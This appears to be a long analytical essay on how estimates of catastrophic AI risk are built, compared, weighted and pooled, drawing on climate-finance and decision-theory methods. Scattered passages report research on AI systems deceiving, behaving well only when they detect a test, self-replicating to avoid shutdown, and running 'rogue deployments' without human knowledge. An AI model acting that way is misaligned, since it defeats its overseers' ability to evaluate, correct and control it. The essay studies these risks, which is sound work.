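Changing the outcome being estimated can change an estimate a lot, even when nobody's beliefs change. Carlsmith's chain gives about 14% for over $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI and 5% for existential catastrophe. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are just as sensitive to definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

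Differences in time horizon are easier to adjust for, though only roughly. If the risk in Carlsmith's estimate were the same every year from 2021, his 5% by 2070 would become about 8% by 2100. But the risk would probably be concentrated in the years after very capable systems appear, so dividing a forecast for 2100 by sixteen would not give a reliable forecast for the next five years.

Policy assumptions are often harder to find. One widely quoted estimate, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts existential risk from AI this century at 10%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that Ord had already assumed a serious effort by humanity to reduce the risk, and argues that the figure would probably be far higher without one. Unlike a climate scenario, which states its policy, Ord's estimate includes a policy forecast that most people who quote it never see. Beard, Rowe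 and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, by contrast, generally read risk estimates as assuming that people continue about the same effort as now, an assumption they suspect overstates future risk.

Two estimates can differ enormously because of their parameters alone. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that influenza research could start a pandemic through a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment. Both used the same simple model, but their estimates were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. A large gap between two AI risk estimates therefore doesn't prove that they assume different accounts of how a catastrophe would happen.

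People who give similar estimates may still disagree about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of an AI catastrophe into four factors and fits them to public statements. To match Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's range of 10–25%, it sets the last three factors at 30%, 30% and 50%. To match Elon Musk's 10–20%, it sets them at 80%, 10% and 10%. The economists who wrote the paper chose these values as illustrations and knew of no expert survey that had asked for them. Still, the values show how two people with similar overall estimates could favour quite different ways of reducing the risk.

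The estimates were also made at different times. Carlsmith chose his probabilities in 2021, and the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work have since become much earlier, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. A new tournament might produce different numbers even with the same participants and questions.

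### Which estimates can be compared

Some pairs match closely enough for the difference to mean something.

| Pair | What changes | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament | Respondents, and whatever models they have in mind | 0.38% and about 3% |
| Carlsmith and his reviewers | Respondents and their parameters | 5% and a median of 9.15% |
| AI researchers and language models | Respondents | Medians of 5% and 10% |
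| The highest-rated risk in the Delphi study, without and with mitigation | Policy | 21.5% and 12% |

Comparing Carlsmith with the superforecasters is much less informative, because their 0.38% is for extinction, whereas his 5% also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. If one in ten of his catastrophes ended in extinction, his probability of extinction would be about 0.5% by 2070, close to the superforecasters' figure for 2100. If nearly all of them did, it would be more than ten times theirs. We cannot say how much the two disagree without knowing that fraction.

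The Delphi results and the tournament differ even more. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's threshold for catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, compared with their 1 million, and that estimates from forecasting tournaments put the risk by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of the gap must come from the difference in thresholds. The rest could come from the respondents, the policy assumption or the inclusion of financial losses, but the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

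Similar estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. The Delphi experts' 17% for misaligned AI is close to the 14% at the fourth step of Carlsmith's chain, but Carlsmith's estimate covers nearly fifty years rather than five, and its damage threshold is ten times higher. SaferAI's method estimates annual losses, which the others do not. Comparing these losses with the other estimates would require a model of how losses from misuse could lead to a lasting collapse or extinction.

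Estimates still differ considerably when they cover the same outcome and horizon. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question for the same year, yet their medians differed by a factor of about eight. Carlsmith's reviewers agreed on an outcome, a deadline and, for the most part, a structure, but about a tenth of the fitted distribution lies at nearly twice their median or higher. The AI researchers also gave widely different answers to a single question, although it had no deadline, so some may have been thinking of a decade and others of centuries. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about advanced AI. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about its timing and risks.

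None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the generator. Carlsmith came closest when he rewrote his six premises as three, but he chose the probabilities so that the two versions would agree. Participants in the tournament may have had very different world models, or they may mostly have assigned different probabilities within similar ones. To find out, researchers could ask one group to estimate the same outcome, by the same date and under the same policy, using two structures, such as Carlsmith's chain and an accumulative account, in which smaller harms build up.

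## What changes when no outcome has been observed

Two papers from 2026 recommend that researchers who model catastrophic AI risk use several models, as climate scientists do. Climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. How much of climate scientists' practice depends on having such records?

### The argument for copying climate science

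Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the AI risk experts at their workshop largely agreed the field will need more than one risk model, partly because different decisions need different models. For example, a regulator who asks whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that gives clear results near the threshold. Someone choosing between safety measures needs a model that shows how each measure reduces harm.

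The other reason is uncertainty about the structure of the models. Jackson and colleagues think an ensemble may be the most defensible way to handle it. They compare this approach to Bayesian model averaging, which researchers in climate science and epidemiology use to combine predictions, giving more weight to models that have predicted well.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes standards of evidence for safety research. It recommends Bayesian or ensemble methods for measuring uncertainty about a model's structure, and calls climate ensembles "a mature precedent". It also notes that alignment research, which tries to keep AI systems' goals compatible with human values, lacks data on how often failures occur.

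Neither paper sets out its argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

- Risk estimates depend on the generator.
- Running several generators on the same question reveals how much.
- Agreement between generators is a reason for more confidence.
- Analysts can give more weight to the generators that predict better.

### Comparing models without outcomes

Analysts can test whether an estimate depends on the generator by replacing the generator and recalculating, without waiting for a catastrophe. This is worth trying on published AI forecasts, where the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has yet changed the generator alone.

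Running several generators will reveal the effect if they all estimate the same outcome. This takes some work because one group might use a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and another a Bayesian network, which maps how each variable changes the probability of others. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing results from such different structures is itself difficult. When the comparison succeeds, analysts can trace a disagreement to the assumption behind it, as the NGFS's second team did when it changed how people in NiGEM form expectations.

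Models can also support the same decision when their estimates of a risk differ. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage from AI-assisted fraud at 100 million and another at 900 million. If identity checks prevent more of the damage than staff training at the same cost in both models, a bank can choose identity checks without deciding which estimate is right. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The agreement could still mislead the bank if both models leave out the same weakness in identity checks.

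They also write that confidence in an estimate increases when models built on different assumptions converge on it. How much it should increase depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be high or low, and two models each classify it correctly 70% of the time. If the models' errors are independent and both classify the risk as high, the probability that it is high is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. If the second model always copies the first, the probability is 70%, the same as with one model.

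Knutti and colleagues could measure how far climate models share errors by comparing each model with observed temperatures. AI risk researchers can check whether their models give similar estimates. But an error is the difference between an estimate and an outcome, so without observed outcomes the researchers cannot measure whether their models' errors are similar, nor can they establish the 70%.

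Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. Some risk modellers also use language models in place of human experts, which is another reason to expect shared errors. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, since the systems supplying the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed.

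### Weighting models by their predictions

Bayesian model averaging calculates the probability of an outcome Y as

P(Y) = Σₘ wₘ P(Y | m)

where P(Y | m) is the probability that model m gives to Y, and wₘ is the weight of that model. The weights add up to one. After each observation, analysts update them by the rule

new wₘ ∝ old wₘ × P(observation | m)

and rescale them so that they again add up to one. A model gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the other models did.

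Weather forecasters can learn quickly this way. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance of rain every day and another gives 20%, and both start with a weight of 50%. If it rains on 30 of the next 100 days, that record is about 17 times as probable under the first model, so the first model's weight rises to 94%.

Two AI risk models could disagree far more and still be much harder to tell apart. Suppose one gives a 25% probability of catastrophe over the next 75 years and the other gives 0.1%, with the risk spread evenly over the period. The yearly risk is then 0.38% in the first model and 0.0013% in the second. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 98.5% in the first and 99.995% in the second, so four such years would hardly change the weights given to the two models.

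| Years without a catastrophe | Weight of the 25% model | Weight of the 0.1% model | Combined risk for the remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 11.9% |
| 25 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 8.3% |
| 75 | 42.9% | 57.1% | – |

The combined risk falls mainly because fewer years remain. Seventy-five years without a catastrophe would not discredit the 25% model, under which that result had a probability of 75%. A catastrophe in any one year would be nearly 300 times as probable under that model and would raise its weight above 99%, but this evidence would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

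Spreading the risk evenly over the years is an assumption. If all the risk in the 25% model came after 2045, four years without a catastrophe now would be no evidence against that model. Because the weights always add up to one, they cannot show that every model in the set omits the same route to catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they contrast AI risk models with flood models, which insurers can check against flood records. They list methods for combining an ensemble's outputs among the questions that still need research, so their proposal does not include a way to calculate the weights.

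Analysts could instead weight forecasters by their record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some evidence of that record from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the two groups started with equal weights, the updating rule would give the experts 79% and the superforecasters 21% after that result alone. Four years without a catastrophe would change the weights far less.

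The experts did worse on some other subjects. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the true figure of 0.01 million. Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would not clearly favour high or low estimates.

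Sarma and colleagues point out that skill at short, well-defined questions may also fail to carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

### Sceptics and worried experts

An earlier event might help test estimates of a catastrophe that has not been observed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

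Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated calls in pairs, in which each person summarised the other's view. Each group could explain the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

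Participants proposed events that might change their minds. They then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down.

| Median estimate | Worried experts | Sceptics |
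|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports such abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it does | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it does not | 22.8% | 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 to an expected 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already contributes 0.1%. The groups also wanted different evidence, with the worried experts caring most about progress in alignment research and the sceptics caring more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that people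 who disagree strongly are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, because if they could, they would already disagree less.

The groups did seem to have different world models. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450 (both dates are medians). The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The median probability of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years was 40% among the worried experts and 30% among the sceptics, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

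The 5% figure describes how much the participants expected to change their estimates. An outsider who treated the two groups as two models, initially weighted equally, would change their estimate much more. If METR or a similar group reported the abilities, the worried experts' weight would rise to 96%, because they had given that event a probability of 25% and the sceptics had given it 1%. The outsider's combined estimate of catastrophe would rise from about 12% to 24%. If 2030 passed without such a report, the worried experts' weight would fall to 43% and the combined estimate to about 10%.

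Near-term events can thus distinguish between world models much better than the absence of a catastrophe can. But the calculation assumes that a group that correctly predicts an event is also right about its consequences. Someone could correctly predict dangerous AI abilities and still be wrong about whether people would keep those abilities under control. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the results in 2030 should count towards a forecast for 2100.

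People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in their *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. This is close to the event in the study, but "plausibly" and "minimal" leave room for argument. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that a person who thinks AI is safe might expect such an event to occur only in some technical and harmless sense, while a worried person would imagine something much more alarming.

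### Climate and nature finance have gaps too

Banks and central banks also estimate losses that nobody has observed. No modern economy has existed in a world 3°C warmer, and no bank has records of losses from a region-wide ecosystem collapse. If analysts can compare models in those cases, it seems unfair to demand more from AI risk researchers.

That is a good reply to anyone who says AI risk models are useless without outcomes. But the amount of relevant evidence varies widely from one risk to another:

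| Risk | Outcomes on record | Not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses from hurricanes | Tracks and insurance claims from many storms | Most of the rarest and largest losses |
| Global warming | More than a century of temperatures, satellite data, traces of past climates | The coming decades at higher levels of carbon dioxide |
| Economic damage from warming | Decades of weather and economic output | A modern economy in a world 3°C warmer |
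| Ecosystem collapse | Collapses of individual fisheries and other ecosystems | Bank losses from a collapse across a whole region |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | Many intrusions, few with a record of AI's part in them | An AI-assisted attack on a catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control over AI | Smaller incidents and tests | Permanent loss of control |

An insurer can check a hurricane model against claims after each storm, though it still has to extrapolate to estimate a once-in-200-years loss. Climate scientists also extrapolate, but they rely on physics that they can test against today's climate, and each year adds to the record. The models that project the fastest warming lost credibility when scientists compared them with past temperatures, then regained some as new data arrived.

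Damage functions rest on weaker evidence, but critics who repeated the calculation behind the NGFS's Phase V damage function still found the faulty data in it. For ecosystem collapse, the records come mostly from places other than the one being assessed. They may not apply there, since even models that fit the same ecosystem equally well can give different predictions of an intervention's effect, as in the study of 110 miniature ecosystems.

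AI-assisted cybercrime is harder to place. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that cyber intrusions are common enough to analyze statistically, so AI-assisted cybercrime would rank well above ecosystem collapse by number of events. But Jackson and colleagues report that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was used, and that damage estimates vary greatly between sources. As attackers come to use AI routinely, fewer attacks without AI will also be available for comparison.

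Lohn observes that existential risk from AI has no history of repeated events, so most of the uncertainty about it comes from ignorance rather than chance.

Nature finance is therefore a closer precedent for AI risk than hurricane insurance or climate physics. It offers little help in choosing weights, because a bank has hardly any more basis for weighting models of a regional ecosystem collapse than AI researchers have for weighting theirs. But AI researchers can publish several models' results side by side without weights, as the NGFS does with its three integrated assessment models.

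### Testing the parts of an AI risk model

Researchers can test some parts of an AI risk model even if nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers give some people access to an AI system and others none, then measure the difference in how well the two groups do at a task. They can compare that difference with the corresponding figure in the risk model.

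In the earlier example of a cyberattack with three stages, AI raised the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 60%. A trial of one stage with 100 novices in each group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too large to distinguish a 10-point improvement from none. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 4 points.

Testing the stages separately would not establish the chance of completing the whole attack. That chance would be 21.6% if the stages are independent, but 60% if the same people succeed at every stage. A trial of the whole sequence could measure it, but not how many criminals would attempt such an attack. That number has to come from incident reports, which are incomplete.

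Evaluations of AI systems provide another kind of evidence. Lohn mentions a finding that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still do not know when a model would begin to deceive people or how society would respond.

An AI system might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and safe systems pass an evaluation 99% of the time. If dangerous systems pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 2.5%. If they detect the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 18.5%. Navaie therefore recommends scepticism towards tests that a system appears to pass.

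He also wants independent teams to try to overturn important safety results, which seems to happen rarely. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot survey cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers, but the result suggests that even the testable parts of AI risk models often go unchecked.

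Carlsmith's chain of premises shows how far such tests could reach:

| Carlsmith's premise | Evidence available before a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Abilities and costs of current systems |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Investment and sales |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build | Experiments on current systems, if the results carry over to stronger ones |
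| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Smaller incidents |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Historical analogies and theory |
| This is an existential catastrophe | Largely a value judgement |

Suppose evidence convinced everyone that the first three premises were certain. Carlsmith's figures for the last three, 65%, 40% and 95%, would then give an overall risk of about 25%. Someone who gave those premises 5%, 2% and 95% would get 0.1%. Even after agreeing on half the premises, people could therefore disagree about the overall risk as much as the sceptics and the worried experts originally did.

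Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model is internally stable where they cannot test it against observed outcomes. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs hardly affect the result, so that errors in them matter less. Shapley values show how much each input contributes to the result. If the inputs' order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent, though Jackson and colleagues accept that coherence does not show accuracy. Generator A in the pollination example would pass both checks and still miss the collapse.

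### Extinction leaves no observers

Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so anyone who looks back after four years will find that humanity has survived, whichever model was right. Some people would therefore say that survival has a probability of 100% under both models, given that someone is there to observe it. The weights would then stay at 50% each instead of moving to 49.6% and 50.4%.

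Others treat survival as evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the shooters meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. Over four years of AI risk, the choice between these views barely matters. After 75 years it would matter more, since the 25% model would have a weight of 42.9% if survival counts as evidence and 50% if it doesn't.

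The lack of observers also skews forecast scores, because people can only score a forecast of extinction if extinction has not happened. Under squared error, where lower is better, a forecast of 25% then gets 0.0625 and one of 0.1% gets almost zero, even if 25% was the better judgement. An insurer who warns of a hurricane can get credit after the storm, but nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who warned of extinction. Rewarding accuracy on this question would therefore favour low estimates whatever the true risk.

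This applies only to outcomes that leave nobody alive. People could observe many of the other catastrophes that forecasters include, such as a permanent loss of human power or a collapse with survivors.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of human-level AI arriving soon can attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Their example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip makers built shared plans around it, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

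Warnings of catastrophe can reduce the risk they describe. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk. If a forecast of 25% prompts safety measures that reduce the risk to 5%, and no catastrophe follows, the forecast will look too high, although it may have been right about the risk without them.

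In AI risk, attackers and defenders both adapt, whereas hurricanes do not respond to forecasts, although people can board up their windows. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models describe attackers and defenders at only a single moment. A model of last year's attacks may fail this year because companies used it to improve their defences.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating a policy assumption, such as "25% if governments take no new measures". But once governments act, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Climate scientists face the same difficulty when the world departs from an emissions scenario, but they can rerun an old model with the actual emissions and compare the result with the temperature record. AI forecasters could do part of this only if they had written down a generator as well as a probability. They could then rerun the generator with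 the policies that governments adopted and compare its predictions with incidents and test results.

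## Ways to combine conflicting estimates, and to decide without combining them

Without outcomes to check against, nobody can work out how much weight each estimate of catastrophic AI risk deserves. People still have to act on estimates as far apart as 0.1% and 25%, which the median sceptic and the median worried expert gave at the start of their debate. They can pool the two estimates, which means merging them into one probability by a stated rule, or keep both and look for an action that would turn out tolerably well under either.

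### Two rules, two answers

The simplest pooling rule averages the probabilities, so estimates of 25% and 0.1% combine to 12.6%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 1 to 55, or a probability of 1.8%.

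Changing the rule therefore divides the headline number by seven, although neither group has changed its mind. The rules also respond to different changes in the estimates:

| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25.1% | 3.1% |

If the sceptics cut their estimate to a tenth, the average hardly moves, but the odds-based figure falls by two-thirds.

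The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging probabilities is right when one model is roughly correct, the others add nothing useful, and we have no idea which one is correct. If the sceptics and the worried experts hold rival world models, and each model is equally likely to be correct, the risk is 12.6%. Bayesian model averaging with equal weights gives the same answer.

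One commenter on the essay simulated a case that favours pooling odds. The forecasters all follow the same stream of evidence but stop at different, unknown moments. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme estimates, so pooling odds does better because it gives extreme estimates more weight. Commenters also report that odds-based pooling has beaten plain averaging on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. This evidence comes from real outcomes, but it covers only questions that people could score.

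The essay's main objection to pooling odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Analysts can rescale the results to reach 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anybody asked about B and C. Similarly, pooled estimates for several routes to an AI catastrophe may not add up to the pooled estimate of the total risk.

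Both rules fail when the experts hold separate evidence. If two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, the combined probability is 10%, which is lower than either estimate. If they start at 10% and each rises to 25%, the combined probability is 50%. Estimates of 0.1% and 25% would combine to 0.03% if both experts started at 50%, and to 3.2% if both started at 1%. But the sceptics and the worried experts had already shared their arguments, so separate evidence is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement.

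The right rule depends on where the numbers came from, and readers can't tell that from the numbers alone. Suppose nine people put the chance of an event at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth person has made a mistake and the average is far too high. But another commenter imagines that the event is catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence. The tenth person may be the only one who looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

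### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn thinks a single probability hides how much the person who gives it does not know. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How confident can you be that a star will come up? | 1/6 | You know of one star |
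| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two faces are known to be blank |

In the branch of mathematics that Lohn draws on, the first answer is called belief and the last is called plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an event, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance, which here comes from the three unseen faces.

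Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). The probability formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the seen ones. If we assumed instead that half the unseen faces had stars, the probability would be 5/12, or 42%.

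A stated probability of 25% fits very different triplets:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first person claims to have no ignorance and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests a third possibility, that people who answer 25% mean belief and know of nothing that counts against a catastrophe. Their triplet would be [0.25, 0, 0.75], with a plausibility of 100%.

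The sceptics and the worried experts could even have the same belief in catastrophe. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. Lohn expects their beliefs did differ, because the worried experts gave positive reasons for concern, but nobody asked either group for more than a probability.

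Merging triplets brings back the problem of choosing a rule. Lohn describes two rules for experts with independent evidence. They differ in how they treat contradictions, where one expert's evidence for a catastrophe meets the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule removes the contradictory part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. For estimates of 0.1% and 25%, the results also depend on what the experts meant by the remaining 99.9% and 75%:

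| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 25.1% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03% | 25.1% |

That is a wider range of answers than the two pooling rules gave. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining triplets can disagree and sometimes produce paradoxes, and that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. Triplets therefore seem more useful for showing what each estimate rests on than for merging estimates. His practical advice doesn't require a combination rule. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Experts may answer these two questions less accurately than they estimate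 probabilities, because they have had less practice.

### Keeping a set of estimates

Economists have a more established way to avoid a single number, called partial identification. They work out every value of a quantity that fits the data and the assumptions they find credible, and report the whole set. Suppose 80% of banks answer a survey and half of those say they test their loans for climate risk. The true share among all banks lies between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the remaining banks test theirs. A researcher who assumes that the banks that did not answer resemble those that did can report exactly 50%, but that figure is only as credible as the assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off that Manski (2026) calls the law of decreasing credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

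Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied the idea to climate models in 2021. Several dozen groups run such models, and past data have not shown which is best, so the three economists objected to merging the projections into one path. They treated each credible model as possibly correct and used an integrated assessment model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Climate scientists can at least use past temperatures to narrow the set of models, whereas for catastrophic AI risk the set would have to include estimates of both 0.1% and 25%.

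### Choosing by regret

A set of estimates can still support a decision. For example, a precaution that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. It is therefore worth buying at the averaged probability of 12.6% but not at the odds-based 1.8%.

Minimax regret is a way to choose an action without combining the estimates. An action's regret under a given estimate is how much worse it would turn out than the best available action if that estimate were right. The decision-maker finds each action's largest regret across the estimates and chooses the action for which it is smallest.

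| | If 0.1% is right | If 25% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with the precaution | 5 | 5 | |
| Expected cost without it | 0.1 | 25 | |
| Regret with the precaution | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Regret without it | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret favours the precaution, since wasting 4.9 is a smaller mistake than losing 20.

People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which picks the action with the least bad worst case. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that the two agree only in special cases. They agree here, but would disagree if the precaution cost 15. Maximin would still favour the precaution, because the worst case would be 15 with it and 25 without it. Minimax regret would reject it, because the largest regret would be 14.9 with the precaution and 10 without.

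Manski adds that a planner who can divide a decision may do better than one who must choose all or nothing. If the precaution applies site by site, and costs and losses scale with the number of sites, taking it at about 80% of sites reduces the largest regret to 3.9, because the planner makes a small mistake whichever estimate is right but avoids a large one.

With two estimates and a choice of all or nothing, minimax regret always gives the same answer as averaging them. Here, both favour the precaution up to a cost of 12.55. With more estimates, the two methods can give different answers. If ten generators give 0.1% and one gives 25%, the average is 2.4%, too low to justify spending 5. Minimax regret still favours the precaution, because it depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. Ignoring how many generators agree is an advantage if the ten are near copies of one another, but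 a drawback if they are independent.

### What robust methods recommend

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret to 100 models of the climate and the economy. The models combine five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world could begin removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five damage functions. They calculated the best path for cutting emissions in each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models.

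The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. When Rennels and colleagues instead treated all the models as equally likely and maximized average welfare, the path took nearly thirty years longer to reach zero. Peak warming on the first path is between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the model. Across all the paths, it goes as high as 5°C.

The minimax path is strict because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. For an error of about 500 billion tonnes, regret is roughly four times as large on average, and the largest regrets are about fifteen times as large. The worst cases come from damage functions in which warming slows economic growth.

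Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the lowest average regret, which reaches zero in 2050 too. They conclude that the result depends little on the form of regret. But ranking paths by average regret is the same as ranking them by average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model is fixed. They chose the low-regret paths from their list of 100 and optimized the equal-weight path separately, so some of the thirty-year gap between them may come from the limited list and not from aversion to regret. The study also leaves out learning, so its policymakers cannot change course as evidence arrives. The preference for fast cuts held under a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future damage.

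In *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (October 2026), Palaisti asked how a bank might divide new lending among 16 American industries without assigning probabilities to the NGFS's four short-term scenarios. No industry could receive more than 12.5% of the lending, so the bank had to lend to at least eight.

Seven industries were good choices in every scenario. The eighth was entertainment in two scenarios and cars in the other two. Minimax regret put 8.9% of the lending into entertainment and 3.6% into cars. When Palaisti measured performance by expected loan losses, this cut the largest regret by 29.1% compared with weighting the scenarios equally. When she also counted an estimate of the interest that borrowers pay for credit risk, the cut was 69.1%, and the choice that varied by scenario was between food and transport.

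The 29.1% gain is worth only about $280,000 on $100 billion of new loans, and average regret across the scenarios rose slightly. The gain also disappears if the bank may put up to 25% into one industry, because the same few industries are then the best choice in every scenario. Palaisti presents the method as a way to find fragile decisions, and it works well for that, since it identified the industries on which the scenarios differed. She varied the scenario but kept one source of climate effects on credit risk, so her results do not measure generator sensitivity.

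### When one generator decides the result

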